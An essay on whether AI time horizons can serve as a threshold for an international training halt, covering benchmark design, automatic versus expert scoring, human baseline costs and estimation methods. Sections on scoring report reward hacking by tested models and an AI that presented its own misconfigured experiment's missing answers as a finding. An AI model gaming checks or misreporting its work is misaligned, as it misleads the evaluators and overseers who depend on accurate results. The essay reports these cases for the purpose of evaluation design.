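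Gotree may also be partly divisible, like the invented program with 40 commands. Epoch points out that an AI without the source code has to devise a structure for the whole program and can't translate it piece by piece. That is a fair reason to treat the design as one task, but once the design exists, several engineers could probably write many of the commands separately.

When the full benchmark came out in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs. The best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to the benchmark's release, excerpted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

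Epoch's leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses the other 15, each in two programming languages, for a total of 30 tasks. The two versions of a program aren't independent, because a model that has worked out how the program behaves can use that understanding in either language. Under METR's square-root weighting, the 30 tasks would count as about 21.

Since the targets are open-source programs, models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, though Epoch does not rule out that it helped.

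A larger limitation is that rebuilding a program doesn't require deciding what it should do. The original program serves as a complete specification, which few real projects have. Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary product development in *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, which tests whether a model can build an entire software product. It extends SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 long software tasks that includes reproducing libraries, cloning applications and making algorithms more efficient.

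### Improving a number

Optimisation tasks need even less specification than a rebuild. The evaluator supplies something that works and asks for a better version, measured by a single number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

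That pilot measured people working with AI, so it does not give a horizon for either model. But it does show that a numerical score records progress throughout the attempt instead of only a final result. To turn such a problem into a week-long task, an evaluator could set the pass mark at the running time that skilled people reach after 40 hours. A stricter mark would make it a month-long task with the same script and scoring code.

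Improvements in optimisation tasks usually get smaller over time. Suppose people cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 in a day, to 32 in a week and to 30 in a month. Only two minutes of running time then separate a month's work from a week's, and one lucky idea or a slightly faster computer could save that much. People can also try different ideas in parallel, so a month of optimisation may be closer to many shorter searches than to one long task. And optimisation is a narrow skill, as the effect of the RE-Bench problems on the horizon of Opus 4.6 showed. A suite for a halt agreement can include optimisation tasks, but they should not make up most of its longest tasks.

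### Work that needs an expert's judgement

TH2 includes tasks closer to what AI researchers do, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's researchers score the designs. If the bar is lower than what the researchers would want for their own work, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 could be "borderline above the bar" on this task without producing one useful design. A government facing a halt would dispute where to set the bar.

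Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people on another TH2 task, which was to score philosophical arguments. This tests judgement, but it seems unlikely to supply the week-long tasks in a suite. Judging one argument probably takes less than a week, and judging a hundred separate arguments is, by METR's definition, a short task done a hundred times. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

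Epoch has tried a different source of expert-graded tasks, its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on five kinds of work Epoch regularly does, including graphic design and planning research projects. They checked each result against a rubric listing the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those two newer models and four others also fell short of the standard for employees.

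Automatic tests rarely catch failures like these. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The report could have looked convincing to anyone who did not check the experiment's settings. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

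Hong and colleagues dropped one task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a company deciding what to automate next, but in a suite for measuring horizons it would hide progress, because removing tasks that models can already do lowers their average score. An agreement would have to forbid removing tasks for that reason or require a correction to the scores.

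### Automatic or expert scoring?

Automatic scoring costs almost nothing per attempt, and a government that doubts a result can run the scoring code again. Expert scoring is slow. If an expert needs four hours to assess each result, scoring six attempts at each of 36 tasks (216 results) would take 864 hours per model, or about five work months. Any serious dispute would require two or three experts per result, which would double or triple the total.

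Automatic scoring has a weakness because AI companies can also use it to train models, by rewarding a model each time it succeeds. Models therefore improve fastest on work that evaluators find easiest to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much. METR found that success rates drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result. Companies' records of the work they delegate to AI suggest a similar pattern.

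When experts do the scoring, a few disagreements can decide the outcome. Suppose a model attempts 36 tasks of 40 hours each, and experts pass half of its results. With the slope of 1 used earlier, its horizon is 40 hours. If stricter experts reject four of those 18 passes, the horizon falls to 25 hours, and if more lenient experts pass four more, it rises to 63. A rival state could therefore contest a halt by appointing its own experts, without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

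Automatically scored tasks are therefore the better basis for a halt threshold. They will probably overstate how well models do research and trigger a halt earlier than expert-graded tasks would, but if the purpose is precaution, halting too early is safer than halting too late. A government that has to stop training will object that its model can rebuild software but still can't run a laboratory. Evaluators should collect expert-graded results too and report them separately, because they would be the best available evidence on whether that is true.

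### Giving credit for unfinished work

The longer a task is, the more information a pass-or-fail score loses. Epoch describes gotree as solved, but even the best AI versions failed one of its 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command that edits date annotations. Under Epoch's own rule, which requires every test to pass, gotree remains unsolved, though few people would call a nearly perfect copy a failure.

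Requiring a perfect score also makes large programs harder because they have more tests to pass, regardless of how long the work takes. If a rebuilt program handles 99.95% of situations correctly, it has a 90% chance of passing 200 independent tests but only a 37% chance of passing 2,000. Part of a month-long task's apparent difficulty could therefore come from how many tests its builder happened to write. A pass mark of 99.9% would remove most of this effect, provided the evaluator sets it before seeing any results.

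Partial scores on a rubric are harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Another approach is to give a long project several checkpoints. A month-long task with a checkable result at the end of each week would show whether a model failed in the first week or the fourth. Timing humans on each stage would also let the early stages be used as shorter tasks. The four results would not be independent, since a model that fails the first stage can't build on it, so they should count for less than four separate tasks.

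### Faulty scoring and cheating

Small faults in scoring code can produce large errors in a measured horizon. If the code for one task in ten rejects every correct answer, a model that should pass half of the 40-hour tasks will pass 45%, and its measured horizon will fall from 40 hours to 33. The error is much larger for a stronger model. One that should pass 90% of those tasks will pass 81%, and its measured horizon will fall from 360 hours (more than two work months) to 171 hours (about one).

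Evaluators may well notice such faults, because a task that every model fails attracts attention. When the best versions of gotree all fail the same test, for instance, someone can check whether the documentation and the running program show the right behaviour. Scoring code that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous, because people seldom investigate a success. If the code accepts every answer on a tenth of the 40-hour tasks, a 40-hour horizon is measured as 49 hours.

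An AI under test may also find a fault and exploit it, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR searches the records of its runs for signs of this with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. Longer tasks make this review harder. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens, or fragments of words, for each attempt. No team could read that much, so reviewers depend on automatic searches to find the parts that matter.

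Evaluators usually want to count a cheating run as a failure, since the model did not do the work. Under a halt agreement, that rule would give a developer close to the threshold little reason to train its model not to cheat, because cheating on tasks the model could have completed honestly would lower its measured horizon. The evaluator should instead close the loophole and run the task again, even if the new attempt takes another 19 days.

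## What does it cost to time people on week-long tasks, and how accurate are the times?

Measuring a task's length means timing people doing it, which is expensive when each attempt lasts a week. For its November 2026 extension, METR approached specialists at $200 to $350 an hour. It ran formal baselines for only three tasks and estimated most of the other times. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon therefore depends largely on estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. An agreement could accept such estimates if they proved accurate, but evaluators can check this only by timing people on at least some of the tasks.

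### How a baseline works

METR's baseliners are contractors, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match them with tasks in suitable fields, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Software records their screens and audio so that reviewers can look for cheating, and METR throws out attempts that used a forbidden AI tool.

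A person's attempt at an HCAST task succeeds if it reaches the same target score that the AI has to reach. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Three successes of 30, 40 and 90 hours have a geometric mean of 48 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 53. People's times tend to differ by ratios rather than fixed amounts, so the geometric mean describes a typical person's time better. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts the AI's results better.

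RE-Bench fixed the time at eight hours and measured the best score each baseliner could get. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Fixing the time suits long tasks because nearly every attempt produces a usable score and the evaluator knows the cost in advance. But it works only for tasks with graded scores, which are mostly optimisation problems.

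Rein, Becker and colleagues collected 563 baselines (timed human attempts) for HCAST, published in 2025, totalling more than 1,500 hours. All the baselines behind METR's first horizon estimates totalled 2,529 hours, or about three hours per attempt. The same hours would cover only 63 attempts at week-long tasks, or 15 at month-long ones.

### The budget

Ordinary programmers are fairly cheap to time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR pays them at least $50 an hour, or at least $8,000 for one 160-hour baseline. Lee doubted that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. The pay would not attract them either, since Kwa and colleagues put the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer at $143.61 an hour, nearly three times METR's minimum.

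At $200 to $350 an hour, 30 tasks with three successful baselines each would cost:

| | Tasks of 40 hours | Tasks of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | $8,000 to $14,000 | $33,000 to $58,000 |
| 90 successful baselines | $0.7 to $1.3 million | $3.0 to $5.3 million |
| The same, if half of all attempts fail | $1.4 to $2.5 million | $6.0 to $10.5 million |
| Hours of work, if half of all attempts fail | 7,200 | 30,000 |

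The last two rows are the realistic ones, because people often fail long tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of half a minute or less (95%), but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks (51%). On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below half. The table assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Some people give up early, which saves money, but others might work past the expected time before they fail. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, the month-long suite would cost $12 million to $21 million.

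Thirty tasks may also be too few, since the earlier calculation gave a range of 36 to 95. With 95 month-long tasks and half of all attempts failing, the cost is between $19 million and $33 million.

That is still small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the largest training runs have become much more expensive since. Governments prepared to halt an industry could easily afford every baseline in the table. A nonprofit evaluator that has to time people again for each new suite would find the expense harder to cover.

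### Specialists and calendar time

Finding enough skilled people is harder than finding the money to pay them. The 95-task suite would take about 95,000 hours, or 48 years of one person's full-time work. Many of the people best qualified to attempt month-long AI research tasks are employed by AI companies, and a rival state could reasonably object to their involvement. Each person can attempt a given task only once and has to keep it secret afterwards.

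The evaluators would also compete for staff with other kinds of AI oversight. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes proposals, including one in Massachusetts, to give outside auditors early access to models and the power to question their developers. Too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and training more may take longer than many expect. A programme of month-long baselines would probably recruit from the same small group.

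Timing people on month-long tasks can also take months. A person working full time needs about a month to put in 167 hours, while someone who fits in ten hours a week around a job needs 17 weeks. Thirty specialists working full time would need about six months for the 180 attempts in the table's month-long column. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI horizons would more than triple in that period. Hiring 180 people at once would shorten the work to a month, but if fewer than three of the six attempts at a task succeeded, the evaluator would need another month to try again.

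Baselines do not require an AI model, so evaluators can start long before any model reaches the threshold. If the best models now have a one-week horizon and the trend continues, evaluators have about seven and a half months before the horizon reaches one month. A trial of each task, a round of baselines and a round of replacements would fit into three months if everyone worked full time. At ten hours a week, they would take almost a year, and the horizon would exceed one month before the work was finished.

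Calendar time is therefore the tightest limit for a one-month threshold. Paying specialists enough to take a month's leave can ease it, but only if someone spends the money early. Timing people is easier for a one-week threshold, though the best models have already reached it. People can fit a 40-hour task into a holiday or four part-time weeks, and an evaluator could finish several rounds in the time it takes the AI time horizon to double.

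### What a failed attempt says about a task's length

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues say that working out how people's chance of success rises with time would take far more baselines per task. They also argue that many failures reveal little about difficulty, because some people lacked the expertise and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps from boredom or interruption. METR's payment scheme made this worse, because a struggling contractor could expect to earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to another task.

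But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose six people attempt a task. Three finish in 20, 30 and 40 hours, and the other three stop at 60 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is 29 hours, well short of a 40-hour work week. If the other three would have finished eventually, each needed more than 60 hours. Counting them at exactly 60 raises the mean to 42 hours, which is longer than a work week and still an underestimate.

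Time limits also make the measured times too short, even if nobody gives up. Suppose the typical person needs 40 hours for a task and the usual spread between people is a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a limit of 60 hours, about two thirds of people finish, and the geometric mean of the finishers' times is 26 hours. Doubling the limit to 120 hours raises that mean to 34. An evaluator who wants an accurate time for a 40-hour task therefore has to be willing to pay some people for three weeks or more.

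ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The size of the correction depends on whether the people who failed would have finished with more time. If someone needed another 20 hours, the task is longer than METR recorded. METR's argument for discarding failures is strongest when the person would never have finished, because then no number of extra hours describes the difficulty. But the reanalysis shows that the choice affects horizons too much to leave to an evaluator's discretion once a halt depends on it.

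Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the baseliners, treating them as if they were an AI model. It was about 1.5 hours, well below the eight hours per task that METR would pay them for. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, which seems right. Still, the result means that a model with a 40-hour horizon is being compared only with the people who finished, not with everyone who tried.

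*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same data to argue instead for comparing AI with people's actual success rate at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50%. The essay does acknowledge METR's view that baseliners had weak incentives to complete long tasks. If people succeed at only a third of month-long tasks, an AI that succeeds at 40% is already better than they are. This is a fair point about human-level performance, but the comparison would make a poor treaty rule because the evaluator could move the threshold by changing how it pays baseliners.

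Better pay arrangements would prevent some failures. Baseliners on long tasks need hourly pay for the whole attempt, so that they lose nothing by persisting, and a large bonus for finishing. But hourly pay rewards slow work. At $350 an hour, a baseliner who stretches a 160-hour task to 200 hours earns another $14,000, and a bonus for speed would have to outweigh that. These incentives mattered little when a typical attempt lasted three hours.

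### Whose time counts

METR says its times are probably longer than experts would need for similar work in their own jobs, because baseliners start without background knowledge. For example, a maintainer finished one repair to METR's own code in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and the result still needed changes before METR could use it.

Yet Kwa and colleagues suspect that the recorded times for the longest tasks are too short, because they leave out failed attempts. METR's times may be both too long for an employee who knows the project and too short for a newcomer who has to succeed. An agreement would have to specify which person it means before anyone could judge whether a time is accurate.

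Newcomers are the better choice for a halt agreement, because an evaluator can hire them for any task, while only a handful of people know a particular project well. The difference between their times may also shrink on longer tasks. If it takes a 40-hour week to learn a codebase, a newcomer needs 80 hours for a job that takes an insider 40, which is twice as long, but 207 hours for one that takes an insider 167, which is about a quarter longer. Nobody has tested this with month-long baselines, and a larger project may well take longer to learn.

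A baseliner's general skill affects the recorded time, as does their knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times shorter. They watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had forgotten, such as how to set up a network connection. A baseliner who had used the same tools the week before could have been much faster.

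This error is most troublesome when stronger people get the harder tasks. Evaluators have good reason to assign tasks this way, because weaker baseliners would often fail and waste weeks of pay. Suppose average baseliners attempt the 10-hour tasks, and people who work twice as fast attempt tasks that would take an average baseliner 160 hours. The evaluator records the longer tasks as 80-hour tasks. A model that progresses from the 10-hour tasks to the longer ones has doubled its time horizon four times, but the chart shows three doublings. If that took 14.4 months, the true doubling time is 3.6 months and the measured one is 4.8.

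ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not released the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. Of the errors the reanalysis identifies, only this one could change the doubling time. An evaluator could check for it cheaply by having the same people attempt both short and long tasks. If the specialists who do the 160-hour tasks are twice as fast as other baseliners on 10-hour tasks, the evaluator can correct for the difference.

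### Baseliners who use AI

Most baseline rules forbid AI tools, because the measure compares AI with people. METR allowed them for RE-Bench baseliners, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores and therefore the pass marks.

By late 2026, letting the people being timed use AI would change their times substantially. In METR's optimisation pilot, people assisted by Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as those with the older Opus 4.6. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes 40 hours with the older assistant would take 22 with the newer one. Every new model would then shorten the recorded times and lower the measured horizon of the next model tested. An AI company could stay under a one-week threshold because its previous model had sped up the people being timed.

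Baselines for an agreement should therefore bar people from using AI, but a ban is harder to enforce over a month than over an afternoon. Ninety successful baselines of 167 hours would produce about 15,000 hours of recordings. Watching them at ten times normal speed would take 1,500 hours, so reviewers would have to rely on spot checks or software. Alternatively, people could work in a supervised office on computers without internet access. Their times would be easier to defend in a dispute, but people with families and jobs would be harder to recruit.

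A ban may also make the times less representative. Programmers who use AI every day may become slower without it, so a baseline recorded in 2027 could be longer than one recorded for the same task in 2024. The pilot can't show whether this is happening, because everyone in it had an AI assistant. The possibility is a reason to collect unaided baselines soon, while many people still remember how to work without AI, and to keep them.

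### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

METR's usual calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, even though that time may come from only one or two people, and for some tasks from no one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same simplification for lack of raw data, and acknowledges that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain instead, the intervals became only 14% wider. The increase is surprisingly small given how much people differ, because random errors partly cancel. If the usual spread between people is a factor of 2.3, a single baseline of a typical 40-hour task could easily come out at 17 or 92 hours. With three successful baselines, the range narrows to between 25 and 65 hours. Across 36 tasks timed this way, with independent errors, the error in the average falls to about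 8%.

So three successes per task are probably enough if there are many tasks, and an evaluator with extra money should spend it on more tasks before more baselines of each. Three may be too few if the suite has very few tasks near the horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the estimate at the time, to about 8 or 20. In a suite that sensitive, one badly timed task could also shift the horizon a good deal.

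Adding more tasks does not cancel systematic errors. If every baseliner is unusually slow, every recorded time is too long. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for such an error assumes that the error is as large as the spread between people, so it is an illustration, not an estimate of METR's actual error. But an evaluator who recruited only from one company or one country's graduates could plausibly make this kind of error, and the published confidence interval would not show it.

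### Why a halt threshold is less forgiving than a forecast

A systematic error barely changed the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's analysis, because it multiplies all horizons by the same number. This shifts the whole trend up or down without making it steeper.

Kwa and colleagues show that an error in the measured horizon matters little to a forecaster compared with an error in the doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and with a doubling time of 218 days the trend would reach one month about 4.8 years after its release. If the true doubling time were twice as long, that date would be another 4.8 years later, but if the true horizon were half as long, it would be only 0.6 years later, the time needed for one more doubling.

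Critics of METR's methods have also found that large changes to the horizons have little effect on forecasts. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's horizons at the stricter 80% success rate are roughly ten times too long, but that correcting them changes forecasts by no more than about a year. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human baseline, but that a stronger baseline moves the projected date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

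A halt threshold uses the horizon itself, so the same errors affect whether a developer has to stop. The table shows what the measured horizon would be for a true horizon of 40 hours under different assumptions, and how far each error would move the date of a halt if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Assumption about the human times | Measured horizon when the true one is 40 hours | Effect on the date of a halt |
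|---|---|---|
| Ignoring failures lowers horizons; correction of 28% | 31 hours | 1.3 months late |
| Ignoring failures lowers horizons; correction of 47% | 27 hours | 2.0 months late |
| All times too short by a factor of 2.3 | 17 hours | 4.3 months late |
| All times too long by a factor of 2.3 | 92 hours | 4.3 months early |

A forecaster can ignore a two-month shift in a trend that has run since 2019. But a developer whose model is measured at 35 hours is below the threshold if the evaluator discards failures, and above it if the evaluator counts them using either of ErnestScribbler's corrections. Governments could use METR's published warnings to argue for either result. One that wanted to continue training could argue that the baseliners were newcomers and that real experts would have been much faster, which would lower the horizon, while one that wanted a halt could point to the discarded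 failures.

The parties could prevent much of this by settling the human times before anyone tests a model on the tasks. They would agree on who counts as a baseliner, how long baseliners may take, whether they may use AI, and how to treat those who fail. They would then record a time for each task and forbid changes after the first model's results arrive. A horizon of 40 hours would mean 40 hours by the agreed times, and no party could reopen it later by arguing that the baseliners were slow.

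Times agreed in advance can still be wrong. If they are all too short by a factor of 2.3, a 40-hour threshold would allow models with a true horizon of 92 hours. To guard against an error of that size, governments that consider a true 40-hour horizon dangerous would have to set the threshold at about 17 hours. According to METR's figures, the best models passed that level during 2026.

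## Can the horizon be measured without timing people?

METR already relies on estimated human times for most of its long tasks. Month-long tasks will increase that reliance, since timing people on 95 of them could cost as much as $33 million. An agreement therefore needs a trustworthy way to estimate these times, or a threshold that doesn't use them.

### Asking experts

The obvious alternative to timing people is to ask specialists how long a task would take. They read the instructions, and perhaps a finished solution, and add up their estimates for each step. According to ErnestScribbler, METR used rough estimates for tasks that no human completed. Some of the estimates are therefore for the tasks people found hardest, and there is no finishing time to check them against.

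Time estimates for long projects can be very imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. If a model succeeded half the time on programs like that one, its horizon could be from two work weeks to four work months.

Averaging over many tasks removes some of the error. If experts are typically wrong by a factor of two on each task and their errors are independent, the average error across 36 tasks is about 12%. But experts may share a bias, for example by forgetting how long it takes to find a solution that looks obvious once they have read it. Errors on individual tasks can also distort the fitted curve. METR (2026) could not rule out that correcting for them would cut the horizons of the strongest models by as much as 60%, which would turn a measured 40 hours into 16.

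A government facing a halt could appoint experts who give low time estimates, which would shorten the measured horizon. To limit this, each side's experts could submit sealed estimates before any model attempts the tasks, and the evaluator could then time people on a random sample. Suppose the evaluator draws ten of 40 week-long tasks and has people complete each one three times. If half of all attempts fail, this takes 60 attempts and costs $480,000 to $840,000. With experts typically wrong by a factor of two and people's times varying by a factor of 2.3, the evaluator could use those ten tasks to estimate the experts' shared bias to within a factor of 1.7 either way, at 95% confidence. Timing 30 tasks would narrow that to a factor of 1.35, but an evaluator timing that many could reasonably time all 40.

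For month-long tasks, the ten-task sample would cost $2.0 million to $3.5 million. It is worth the money because without it nobody can tell whether an estimate is honest or was chosen to suit someone's interests.

### AI judges

An evaluator can also ask a language model for the estimates. *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has no human baselines, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models to estimate how long each problem would take a median AI researcher working without AI. The resulting horizons closely followed a single trend for models released between June 2023 and February 2026.

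A smooth trend doesn't show that the hours are right, because doubling every estimate would leave it just as smooth. The essay acknowledges that METR's baseliners differ from the researcher imagined in the essay, and that this could shift the horizons. A judge might also give longer times to problems it would have trouble solving. Success would then fall smoothly as the estimated time rose, even if people didn't need longer for those problems.

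Calibration can catch some of these errors. The evaluator has the judge estimate how long people would take on tasks with known human times, then corrects its later estimates by the typical difference. This works best for task lengths that people have already attempted, which are mostly short. Suppose a judge is accurate for one-hour tasks, but its error compounds by 5% each time the length doubles. It would be wrong by 16% at eight hours, which is hard to notice when people's own times vary by a factor of 2.3, and by 43% at a work month.

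AI judges have one advantage over experts in a dispute, because any party can rerun the same judge. But a government could just as easily run a different judge, or change the instructions until it got the answer it wanted. The agreement would have to name one model and one set of instructions, which would have to be tested on newly timed tasks of a week or more. A model that only its developer can run would be a poor choice, since the rival state could not repeat the estimates.

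### Inferring difficulty from AI results

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, measures difficulty without timing anyone. In its simplest form, each student has a number for ability and each question has a number for difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

Here a is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, p is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

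The same method works with AI models in place of students and tasks in place of questions. Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, and complete a new task in 12%, 27% and 50% of attempts. Those results fit a difficulty of 3. To convert that difficulty into hours, the evaluator needs some tasks with known human times. If tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 hours have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the new task should take a person about 16 hours, although no person has attempted it.

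*BRIDGE* (2026) uses this approach to estimate human times for benchmarks that have none. It found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and that horizons double about every six months, close to the seven months METR reported in 2025. The agreement supports using the method for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the estimated human times are accurate.

The method is of little use for tasks that no model can do. If every model fails a month-long task, its difficulty could be any high number. The evaluator can't place the task on the scale until some model starts to succeed, and by then models may be close to the threshold.

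The inferred times also depend on what AI is good at. Suppose companies train their models heavily on rebuilding software, and the models start to complete 160-hour rebuilds as often as they complete 40-hour tasks of other kinds. The evaluator would then infer that the rebuilds take people 40 hours, although people still need 160. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would benefit from that mistake, and a government that wanted a halt could fairly object that the inferred "human hours" no longer measure how long people take.

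### Does difficulty keep rising with human time?

The October 2026 reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses item response theory differently. It keeps METR's human times but treats them as evidence of a task's difficulty, so a task can be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests. It also allows for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs. Repeated runs were more alike than METR's standard curve would predict if they were independent. Under that assumption, a model would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of the tasks it attempts, but the real share was 83%.

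Outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost linearly with human time. Allowing for the flat stretch changed the estimates considerably for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some outside METR's 95% interval. Allowing for it barely changed the curves for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust the horizons of current models. It still matters, because nobody predicted it and there could be another between a week and a month.

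Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, and sketch a possible future in which difficulty levels off for tasks longer than a day and then climbs steeply. Either change would disrupt an agreement. The table shows how long the best models would take to go from a 40-hour horizon to a 160-hour one if AI ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months.

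| Difficulty added by each doubling beyond 40 hours | Time from 40 to 160 hours |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much as before | 1.8 months |
| The same as before | 7.2 months |
| Twice as much as before | 14.4 months |

If the first row is right, governments that treat a one-week horizon as a warning would have less than two months before the horizon reached one month. To check this, they would need to plot the difficulty of individual tasks against measured human times, using tasks from about 20 to 300 hours and several models that can complete some but not all of them. Fitting METR's usual curve to the new tasks would not work, because that curve assumes the relationship between difficulty and time is a straight line. Using estimated times would be risky, because an expert or AI judge who consistently overestimated month-long tasks could create a false flat stretch in the plot.

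The reanalysis also suggests a way to avoid using hours. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). An agreement could therefore set its threshold at a level of ability, such as the level needed to complete half of a named set of tasks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This is a serious problem for forecasting how fast AI will improve, but less so for a halt threshold, which only has to establish whether a model is above or below a line. Explaining why the line belongs where it does is harder. A minister can understand why AI that does a month of skilled work might be dangerous, but an ability score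 of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to work that people recognise.

### Converting scores from other benchmarks

Evaluators run many benchmarks besides METR's, and converting their scores into hours would be cheaper than writing new tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for several fields. Where METR had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it fitted its usual curve. Where it had only an overall percentage, it could not work out both the horizon and the slope, so it assumed the average slope from its original suite, which is about 0.87 in this report's formula.

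The assumed slope has a large effect on the estimated horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of a benchmark's tasks, all of which take people about four hours. Its horizon is 20 hours if the slope is 0.87, but 40 hours if the slope is 0.6, which is roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6. A government could therefore accept the benchmark, the human times and the score, and still dispute whether the model's horizon had reached a 40-hour work week.

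Conversion also fails if human time doesn't predict what AI can do. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding as one field where METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that METR's curve and a rival formula ranked models almost identically. The paper still treats the horizons as specific to that benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the number of attempts by each model.

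A general capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies a form of item response theory to whole benchmarks. To convert ECI scores into hours, a forecaster fits a line to the models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, then estimates a newer model's horizon from its ECI score. Such estimates could have filled the gap between May and November 2026, when METR added no models to its chart.

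One such conversion looks much too high when compared with a later measurement. Naam reports an ECI-based horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models on 1 September 2026. The horizon at 50% must be longer, and with a slope of 1 it would be 107 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours for recent models. A shallower slope would widen the gap. With a threshold of a work week, an agreement that relied on the index would have stopped training based on an estimate at least 2.7 times too long.

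Converting benchmark scores into time horizons is useful for deciding which models to test first. But a converted score should not trigger a halt by itself, because a government could easily dispute the choice of benchmarks, the fitted line or the models used to fit it. Most benchmarks are also public, so a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them.

### Records of real work

AI companies now give their agents thousands of research and engineering tasks and record how often they succeed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents had completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. If these tasks typically take 2.8 hours, the October figure implies a horizon of 2.2 hours with a slope of 0.6, or 2.4 hours with a slope of 1. METR's work week is about 17 times as long as that horizon.

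Naam argues from such records that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. At 80% success, the ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google DeepMind's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The gaps of 33 and 41 times mentioned earlier are smaller because they compare the same models. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

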